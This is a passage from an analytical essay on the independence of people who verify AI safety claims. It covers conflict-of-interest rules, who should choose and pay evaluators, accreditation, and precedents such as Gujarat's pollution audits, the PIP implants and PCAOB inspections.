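Compliance reports are a less technical kind of evidence. A hospital that plans to send patients' records to an AI company may ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls over data, such as who can log in and what the system records. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period, often several months. Many companies use software to gather evidence for the auditor, so the report depends on both the software that produces the evidence and the auditor who checks it.

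In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of helping to produce fraudulent reports. In *Delve*, the writer claims to work for one of several hundred clients whose draft reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main allegations are that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence for things like access reviews and logging. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, a competing vendor, adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports shared nearly identical text.

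Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The claims remain allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver finds them specific enough to take seriously but has not independently verified them.

Delve's reply about templates fairly answers the point about identical text, since companies with similar controls can describe them in the same words. Templates would not explain a test result written before the test period ended. An investigator could check that allegation by comparing the drafts' dates with the observation periods, and the reported results with clients' own system logs.

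Delve's statement that auditors are responsible for the opinions could be true even if the allegations are too. An auditor might have signed conclusions that someone else had drafted, without examining the evidence. The report would then carry the name of an independent firm that had not made its own judgment. An honest auditor could also be misled if a client or its software supplied invented evidence and the auditor checked only that the file was complete. In either case, the hospital would see the same favourable opinion.

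### What to ask about the evidence

Someone relying on the 99% certificate should first ask who commissioned the test requests. A test funded by a developer can still have value if the test maker controls what it publishes. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model, but Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Epoch reported that the model scored 2% on the hardest problems and noted that technical failures had affected 8 of the 48.

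Comparisons between developers are also unfair if only one of them saw the requests beforehand. Epoch AI has moved away from exclusive access for some of its newer work. According to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it sells access to the programs that check solutions, but grants it uniformly and to no one exclusively. Equal access makes a ranking fairer, but it wouldn't make the 99% claim reliable, because if every developer had trained on the same 300 requests, every measured block rate would be too high.

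The relying party should then ask what went unpublished, especially how many attempts came before the successful one. Suppose a developer's claim is false because its safeguards really block only 98.5% of requests. They would block all 300 requests in a random test only about once in 93 tries. But if the developer privately tested 27 equally good variants, each on a new set of requests, there is about a 25% chance that at least one would get a perfect result. A certificate for that variant could describe its test accurately and still mislead anyone who didn't know about the other 26.

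The last question is whether an outsider could repeat the test. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems for which a computer program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust Epoch's grading. But checking a proof doesn't reveal the failed attempts, and Epoch observes that the methods people use to get AI to solve such problems have been opaque, including how many people have tried.

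The maker of a chemical weapons test can't safely publish its requests, but it can give its written procedure to a second qualified laboratory and ask for 300 new requests. If the safeguards block all 300 of the original requests but only 280 of the new ones, either the developer has tuned its filter to the original set or the two laboratories have read the procedure differently.

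## Rules against conflicts of interest, and who should choose and pay the verifier

A hospital that asks who commissioned a test may discover that the certifier has a tie to the developer. The hospital can't remove that tie, but regulators, developers and verifiers can adopt rules that remove such ties. The table lists the main rules roughly from weakest to strongest. The ranking is rough because the rules address different ties. For example, a ban on owning shares does more than rotation to prevent conflicts from share ownership.

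| Rule | Tie it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any tie that the verifier has to declare | The tie itself |
| Recusal | One person's shares, relatives or job talks | Ties of the whole organisation, such as its income |
| Bans on ties | Shares, consulting work, pay that depends on the finding | Friendships, a shared outlook, hope of future work |
| Cooling-off periods | Recent or imminent jobs at the developer | Shares kept after leaving, and loyalties that outlast the period |
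| Fixed fees, agreed in advance | A reward for this particular finding | The developer's choice of whom to hire next time |
| Rotation | Income from years of repeat work | The developer's choice of each new verifier |
| Assignment and payment by someone else | Fees, repeat work and verifier shopping | Dependence on the developer for access, and the interests of whoever assigns |

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use recusal when they write treatment guidelines. Under their rules, which Bak-Coleman cites, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could likewise stop an employee who owns the developer's shares from scoring borderline answers in the 99% test. Recusal is harder in a small team. METR assessed Anthropic with the equivalent of about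 two and a half full-time people, so a single recusal could have removed much of its expertise.

US law sets a one-year cooling-off period for auditors of company accounts. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI auditors to cover both people who join an auditor from a developer and people who leave an auditor for a developer. These periods would be more burdensome in AI than in accounting, because the pool of specialists is so small and developers can pay them more than evaluators can.

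Rotating evaluators reduces the reward for pleasing a client. In the earlier example, an evaluator charging $200,000 a test hoped for four more, so an unwelcome finding put $800,000 at risk. If no evaluator could test the same developer more than twice in a row, an unwelcome finding would risk only $200,000 on the first test and no immediate income on the second. But each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems, and with so few qualified evaluators, the first might soon return. As a compromise, US law requires a company's lead audit partner to change every five years but lets the firm stay. This weakens personal loyalties, but the firm could still lose income by displeasing the client.

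### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

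Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 when they knew about the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't, but this didn't make up for the $4 increase in advisers' suggestions. Estimators earned less, and advisers more, when the conflict was disclosed.

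Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, and they may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Either could happen with the 99% certificate. Suppose a certifier discloses that it owns the developer's shares, and readers assume that such certifiers pass 40% of false claims instead of the honest verifier's 20%. After a pass, readers would be 69% confident in the claim instead of 82%. But if the disclosure has made the certifier more lax, and it actually passes 60% of false claims, they should be only 60% confident.

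The experiment was a short game between strangers. Later studies found conditions in which disclosure works better. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when people could punish a misleading adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them refused it if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule may therefore help most before any test begins, by discouraging evaluators from buying shares or taking consulting jobs.

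Disclosures also help people other than the relying party. A hospital may not know how to interpret a note about an evaluator's talks about a job, but critics and rival evaluators do. Much of Bak-Coleman's case against METR relies on facts that METR itself disclosed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for taking the choice of verifier away from the company under review comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit environmental audits by private firms, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years, and left the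 rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, repeating a random sample of about 20% of the auditors' readings at the same plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed better with the back-checks.

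Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had picked a passing number instead of measuring.

Passing an audit under the old system was therefore very weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit and auditors reported at most 7 of those, so they passed at least 52 of the 59, or 88%. Even if auditors passed every plant that complied, complying plants were only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as plants over the limit. A pass would then raise the probability that a plant complied from 41% to 44%.

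Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, they would have passed about 18% of the plants over the particulate limit, and a pass would have raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement came from the changed incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

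The plants' average emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator wrote random assignment into its audit rules.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the results, because the treated plants got the first three changes together. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, since an auditor with no client to please can still save money by inventing readings. Or back-checks might have been enough by themselves, if auditors feared exposure more than they valued repeat business. The fee matters too, because an auditor who is paid less than a proper measurement costs has a reason to cheat, no matter who chose the auditor. The accuracy bonus began a year later, but for all the treated auditors at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a year's experience.

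Some of this should carry over to AI. Anyone who hires a verifier can pay a second laboratory to repeat a random part of the verifier's work, and the 99% test would suit this well if the verifier kept its requests and answers. Clients can also pay verifiers for accuracy wherever a back-check can measure it.

Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to take the same standard measurements, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and only a few evaluators can test them in depth. If a regulator picked one of four evaluators at random, the developer would know it was likely to deal with each of them again. The evaluator would also still need the developer's cooperation, while a pollution auditor mainly needs access to the chimney.

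The largest difference is that Gujarat's plants had to submit their audits to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, so they had a reason to clean up once auditors began to tell the truth. A developer that signed the White House accord faces no such penalty for a bad report. More truthful AI audits would still help relying parties judge the 99% claim, but the fall in pollution in Gujarat is weak evidence that such audits would lead developers to improve their safeguards.

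### The evaluators' own standard

AI evaluators have so far relied mainly on the weaker rules, many of which they wrote themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR and SecureBio were also among the founding members, so several of the organisations the standard is meant to govern helped write it.

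Two clauses deal directly with independence. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", meaning the developer under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist turns the second clause into specific questions, including whether a competitor of the developer holds shares in the evaluator (item 3) and whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" (item 5).

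SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the standard. It accepts money from some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, refuses it in other cases, and discloses which it has done. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls its public report, though developers see the report first and can identify confidential business information for redaction. They can't use redactions to hide poor performance, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

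SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test tasks entirely private and comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on the shared tasks. If a developer had tuned its model to the shared tasks, the model would score lower on the private ones. In the 99% test, this comparison would reveal a leak that a declaration of interests would miss.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 about some ties. Its signatories want no frontier AI company to own or govern the evaluators inside AI companies, or to have "other significant commercial business" with them, and they want no payment or reward to depend on the evaluators' findings. Evaluators should also "disclose and mitigate" other conflicts. As worded, the letter permits a developer to pay its evaluator if the amount doesn't depend on the result.

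Some of the letter's conditions apply to developers instead. The signatories want each company to bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. They also want evaluators to be funded in a way that doesn't make them fear for their income after an unflattering report. Declaring interests can't remove that fear, but the letter doesn't say who would provide the money.

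### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his second article, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He compares its 19 pages with the one-page policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and complains that the Forum ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. As an example, he imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares, and left to start an evaluation firm funded by their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

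| Tie | AEF-1 | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Recent employment or consulting | Checklist covers only simultaneous work | Only the general duty to disclose and mitigate |
| Job offer from the developer | No specific question | Only the general duty |
| Control by a competitor | A competitor's shares must be disclosed; control is not barred | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies |
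| A sister's shares | No specific question | Only the general duty |
| A donor's stake in the developer | No specific question | Only the general duty |

The objection about recent employment is the strongest, because the remedy, disclosure, is standard elsewhere and easy to adopt. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. If AEF-1 used the same period, many AI evaluators would have to declare past work for developers. They could still carry out evaluations, and readers would know about that past work.

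The general clause and the checklist can give different results when an evaluator is discussing a job with a developer. METR's checklist answer didn't cover one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, but METR disclosed them elsewhere. A conscientious evaluator can therefore do what section 2.4 intends without being asked a specific question, but a less conscientious one could complete every item on the checklist truthfully and leave the talks out. Disclosure is also a weak remedy here, because an evaluator who is negotiating a salary with a developer should not be assessing that developer. Recusal would cause little disruption if the talks began before the assessment did.

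The letter's condition covers all frontier AI companies, but Section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers only the developer under evaluation, so a firm that Anthropic controlled could evaluate OpenAI without breaching the standard. Neither document clearly rules out a minority shareholding, such as the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire. Banning every small stake would be excessive. It makes more sense to ask whether the shareholder can appoint directors, see confidential findings or withdraw money that the evaluator needs.

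Relatives and donors are harder to regulate because there is no obvious point at which to stop counting ties. A rule could cover stock above a stated value held by spouses, parents, children and siblings, as long as the evaluator can reasonably find out about it. For donors, an evaluator could publish the percentage of its budget that comes from people or foundations with large stakes in the developer under review. Few readers would care if the figure were 2%, but at 60% the grants would deserve as much attention as a fee.

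Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Those donors no longer stand to profit personally. But the charity has more to give away if the developer's shares rise, so an evaluator that depends on its grants could still benefit.

Gaps in the checklist don't show that any evaluation was biased. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", since METR has published findings that a captured evaluator would have suppressed. The letter's signatories had already acknowledged in September that their list was not comprehensive and that evaluators needed "far more work" to be effective. Adding a few questions to the checklist could close most of the gaps, but under either document a developer could still decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

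### Who should pay

Changing who pays the verifier helps most when it also changes who chooses it. If developers paid into a common fund but each still picked its own evaluator, lenient evaluators would get more work. Evaluators would gain nothing from leniency if a regulator assigned them, even if it sent each developer the bill.

| Payer | Why it might want an accurate finding | Why it might not |
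|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find faults before attackers do | To have a pass to show customers |
| Industry levy | No single developer controls the money | Developers may share an interest in easy tests |
| Philanthropy | Donors want AI to be safe | Donors may own stakes in developers, or care about only some risks |
| Insurer | It pays if the safeguards fail | It pays only up to a limit, and wants to keep the developer's business |
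| Customer | It suffers if the safeguards fail | It would rather let another customer pay |
| Government | It answers to the public | It may want its own country's developers to win |

Bond ratings provide some evidence of what happens when the payer changes. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P also began to charge issuers in 1974, after which S&P's rose to match. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, it is unlikely that S&P's ratings rose because the bonds had become safer, although this was not a randomised experiment.

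Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check may end up approving those companies without real scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on a single client.

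An industry levy could replace these payments. A charge of 0.1% on combined revenue of $50 billion, for example, would raise $50 million a year, enough to run several organisations of METR's size. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar fee. A neutral federal clearinghouse would collect the money, accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would not choose their own auditors. This is close to the Gujarat system, but the fee would be opt-in. A developer that disliked its first audit could stop paying, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep developers happy. A compulsory levy would avoid that problem but would need a law.

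Philanthropy lets evaluators study risks that no customer will pay to investigate. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht credits safety-focused funders with sustaining evaluators in the field's early days, but warns that these ties could become a political burden because they create visible conflicts of interest. An evaluator with many donors would depend less on any one of them, just as an accounting firm with 100 clients can survive losing one.

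Insurers have a financial reason to assess risk accurately. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that wrongly believed the 99% claim would charge too little and lose money when the safeguards failed.

This works only for losses that insurers would pay. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a safeguard failure causes $5 billion of harm, and the developer's policy pays at most $100 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. An audit costing $2 million that halved the risk would save the public $25 million a year and the insurer $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't commission it. Insurers may also exclude AI risks, a question that Brundage and colleagues want governments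 to settle quickly. Insurers can also have ties to AI evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman and the list of signatories to the Forum's letter.

Customers have good incentives but find it hard to share the cost. If one hospital pays $200,000 to test the 99% claim, others can wait for the result. A common explanation for the rating agencies' switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Large customers could form a group to split the cost, or a government could require a test before it buys.

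Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. That caution is reasonable for a permanent system, but experiments could start now. A group of developers could pool funds, let someone else assign the evaluators for a year, and pay another laboratory to repeat a random sample of the tests.

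### Governments as verifiers

A government can pay for testing out of taxes and do the work itself. The two best-known bodies that do this are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute. Neither needs a developer's fees, and their staff can work with classified information about weapons, which would help in designing the chemical-weapons test. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than most private evaluators had at the time.

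These bodies still depend on developers for access where testing is voluntary. They also belong to governments with an interest in the result. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI, while his department was promoting exports of American AI. The findings may be correct, but readers have the same reason to be careful as when a developer tests a rival's model. Britain has a milder conflict, because its institute tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI while its government has cooperation agreements with both companies, signed partly to attract investment.

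Political interests can work for or against a developer. A government might want a harsh finding against a company that had criticised it, or a quick approval before an election. Conflict-of-interest rules written for private firms would miss both cases, because officials can have these motives without owning shares or expecting a job. The protections that help are published criteria, staff whom ministers can't easily dismiss, and reports detailed enough for others to check. Brundage and colleagues say that public reporting by governments is uncommon, except that the British institute publishes a relatively large amount about its methods and findings.

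The United States had a dispute about published criteria in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, by 1 August, for reviewing advanced AI models. Officials finished it on time, but Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they might never see.

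On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress, on the centre-left. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but they object to secrecy about the reviews' standards, requirements and structure. They argue that a process known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture. They also point out that the reviews could give the government power to deny or restrict public access to a model.

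The signatories are right to distinguish the requests used in a chemical-weapons test from the block rate required to pass. There are good reasons to keep the requests secret, but they don't apply to the required rate. If that rate is secret, a relying party that hears a model has passed can't tell whether the model's safeguards block 99% of requests or 90%. It also can't tell whether officials held a company they favour to the same threshold as others.

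The Federation of American Scientists expects political influence on US agencies to grow, because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the agencies' independence and the weight given to their expertise. This is partly why its proposal has the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the tests itself. But an administration that could pressure CAISI might also pressure a federal clearinghouse, which would decide who audits whom.

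Joint testing by several governments offers some protection against conflicts of interest, because their interests differ. In July 2025 Singapore, Japan, Britain, France, Kenya and other members of an international network of AI institutes announced a joint exercise in evaluating AI agents. Kenya has no leading developer to protect. If its institute and Britain's ran the 99% test separately and got the same result, it would be hard to attribute that result to either country's industrial policy. The institutes would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

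## Accreditation, inspection and liability of verifiers

Conflict-of-interest rules work only if someone checks whether verifiers obey them, and they don't address incompetence in honest verifiers. Many industries handle both problems through accreditation, a formal finding by a higher body that a verifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. People often confuse it with certification, which is a finding about a product, a system or a claim. In the running example, the evaluator certifies the 99% claim, while an accreditor would examine the evaluator and might never see the model itself.

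A licence is legal permission, so a firm that does the work without one breaks the law. Accreditation is often voluntary, though a law can make it a condition of getting a licence. A professional qualification belongs to a person, so an accountant who changes jobs keeps it, whereas accreditation stays with the firm and covers only the kinds of work that the accreditor listed. Accreditation for auditing data security doesn't cover testing chemical-weapons safeguards, even if the firm offers both services.

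### The chain behind an AI management-system certificate

The most developed accreditation system in AI covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Three other standards govern the bodies that certify companies and the bodies that accredit those certifiers.

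| Body under examination | Standard it must meet | Examiner | What the examiner looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifier | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, controls, internal audits |
| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | National accreditation body | Auditors' competence, impartiality, case files, conduct during real audits |
| National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies from other countries | Its assessors, its procedures and how it treats certifiers |

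The certifier first reads the developer's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people do what the documents describe. If the developer passes, the certifier returns every year for a smaller audit and repeats the full one after three years. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier can't sell consultancy on management systems, and someone outside the audit team must decide whether to certify the developer. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology.

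The accreditation body reviews files at the certifier's office and sends assessors to watch the certifier's auditors at work. In Britain this body is UKAS. EU law allows one accreditation body per member state and forbids it to seek profit or compete with certifiers. The United States has several, of which ANAB is the best known. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under an international agreement, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in the others.

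Everyone in this chain could do their job well without learning anything about the 99% claim. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum block rate. It requires the developer to set objectives, assess risks and choose controls, and the developer may leave out listed controls if it gives reasons. A developer's procedure might be to test the safeguards before each release, record the result and have a manager approve it. If the safeguards block 80% of requests, and the manager reads that figure and signs, the developer has followed its procedure. An auditor might question the manager's judgment, but 80% is not below any minimum in the standard.

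In January 2025, Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued by Schellman, a certification body accredited by ANAB. The certificate is some evidence that Anthropic has an organised process for managing AI risks, but it provides almost no evidence about what share of dangerous requests any version of Claude refuses.

Accreditation for testing would be more relevant. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, covers named test methods and requires laboratories to estimate measurement uncertainty and, where possible, compare their results with those of other laboratories. Several evaluators could run the 99% test on the same model, and an accreditor could investigate any whose block rate was far from the others'. But accreditation needs an agreed method. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously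 difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If an accreditor settled too early on a test made up of blunt requests, all accredited laboratories would get the same wrong result.

Desai, who heads Schellman, wants assessors under the White House accord to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before work begins, document their methods and undergo independent quality review, with accreditation "where appropriate". Most of the list is sensible, even though her firm sells accredited assurance, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Accreditation needs the most care because the existing scheme covers management systems. A rule that simply required accreditation would therefore favour firms that are good at auditing procedures over those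 that are good at breaking safeguards.

### Who checks the accreditor

There is an old objection to the peer evaluations at the top of the chain. A hospital needs a verifier because it can't check the developer. It can't check the verifier either, so it needs an accreditor and, for the same reason, someone to check the accreditor. The sequence has to go on for ever, stop at a body that people trust without a check, or loop back on itself, as it does when accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing moves trust from the people who do the work to the people who audit them, but doesn't remove the need for it, and that others then start to ask who audits the auditors.

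The objection is weaker than it seems, because a check can be useful even if it is open to doubt. The earlier verifier had a 30% chance of capture, and its pass raised belief in the claim from 50% to 68%. Suppose a reliable accreditor would approve 95% of honest verifiers and 10% of captured ones, but the accreditor also has a 30% chance of capture, in which case it approves everyone. Every higher body has the same approval rates and the same chance of capture.

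| Levels of checking above the verifier | Chance of capture in a verifier that gets approval | Belief in the claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 68% |
| One | 14% | 74% |
| Two | 9% | 77% |
| Three | 8% | 78% |

One level of oversight helps noticeably, but levels beyond the third add almost nothing. This calculation assumes that each level fails independently. If one industry captured all of them together, belief would stay at about 68% however many levels were added. The value of a higher body therefore depends mainly on whether it differs enough from the body below it to fail independently.

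Accreditation bodies may have different incentives from evaluators, because an evaluator might earn half its income from one developer, while an accreditation body has many certifiers as clients and can withstand losing one. At each level of the ISO system, though, the organization being checked still pays its checker, and where accreditation bodies compete, a certifier that dislikes one can approach another.

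The body that oversees verifiers may have public powers. A private accreditor can do little more than withdraw its approval, but a regulator can demand records, impose fines and ban a firm from the market, so a verifier can't escape it by switching to another overseer.

An accreditor may also have an easier question to answer, because it doesn't have to know the true block rate. It can check whether the evaluator sent the 300 requests it reported, or repeat a sample of them, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. This seems to me the best of the replies, but Power's work gives a reason to be careful with it. He found that auditors facing a complex organisation tend to check its system of controls instead of the work that system is supposed to control. This is easier, but auditors can do it correctly and still miss what everybody wanted to know.

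### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that surgeons placed in several hundred thousand women worldwide. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Throughout that time, PIP held a valid certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

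TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a firm, usually private, that a government designates to check products under EU law. Under the directive then in force, PIP could choose a route in which the notified body examined the implant's design, audited the company's quality system and inspected it periodically, but did not have to test implants from the production line. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

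Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. In February 2017 the EU court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when a careless body must compensate them. Schmitt then lost in Germany because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious.

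A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the firm had been negligent. A central issue in the French cases was whether the auditors should have noticed that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. If a factory buys enough gel for 10,000 implants in a year and sells 40,000, even someone who knows no chemistry can see from the invoices and sales figures that something is wrong.

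TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had the official designation that accreditation is supposed to support, and PIP's fraud still went on for years. Its staff were skilled and had a question they could answer, but the question was about PIP's procedures, and PIP controlled what the inspectors saw. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, together with tests of samples.

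For the 99% claim, the equivalent fraud would be to give the evaluator a well-protected model and sell customers a less protected one. An evaluator could check for this with little effort by opening an ordinary customer account under another name, sending some of the same requests and comparing the answers. Few accreditation files would show whether the evaluator had done this.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

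Financial auditing has a longer record of what happens when a public body inspects auditors. Until 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the time that Enron, an energy company whose accounts Andersen had approved, collapsed in an accounting fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

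The board differs from the firms it inspects in all the ways described above. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and it is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. It can fine firms and bar them from auditing. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't redo the audit. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. If a firm fixes weaknesses in its quality controls within 12 months, the board keeps the part of its inspection report that describes them confidential.

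In 2021, the inspectors found that 34% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The figure rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20% between 2023 and 2024. An auditor can reach the right opinion on thin evidence, so these rates don't show how many sets of accounts were wrong. Inspectors also mostly choose audits that look risky, so the rates don't describe the average audit. A change in how inspectors choose audits could change the rates even if audit quality stayed the same.

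Comparisons between companies are better evidence of an effect. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their country and others refused. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that refused may also have differed in other ways.

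*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after auditor inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted audited figures more. In terms of the earlier calculations, investors acted as if the auditor's likelihood ratio had risen.

Oversight also reduced the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed. The United States had enough other auditors to manage without them. Few organisations can test frontier models, so if strict inspection drove out two of them, the remaining evaluators might be better on average but too few.

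Inspectors can also have the problems they police. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, recruited former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let it revise its files in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

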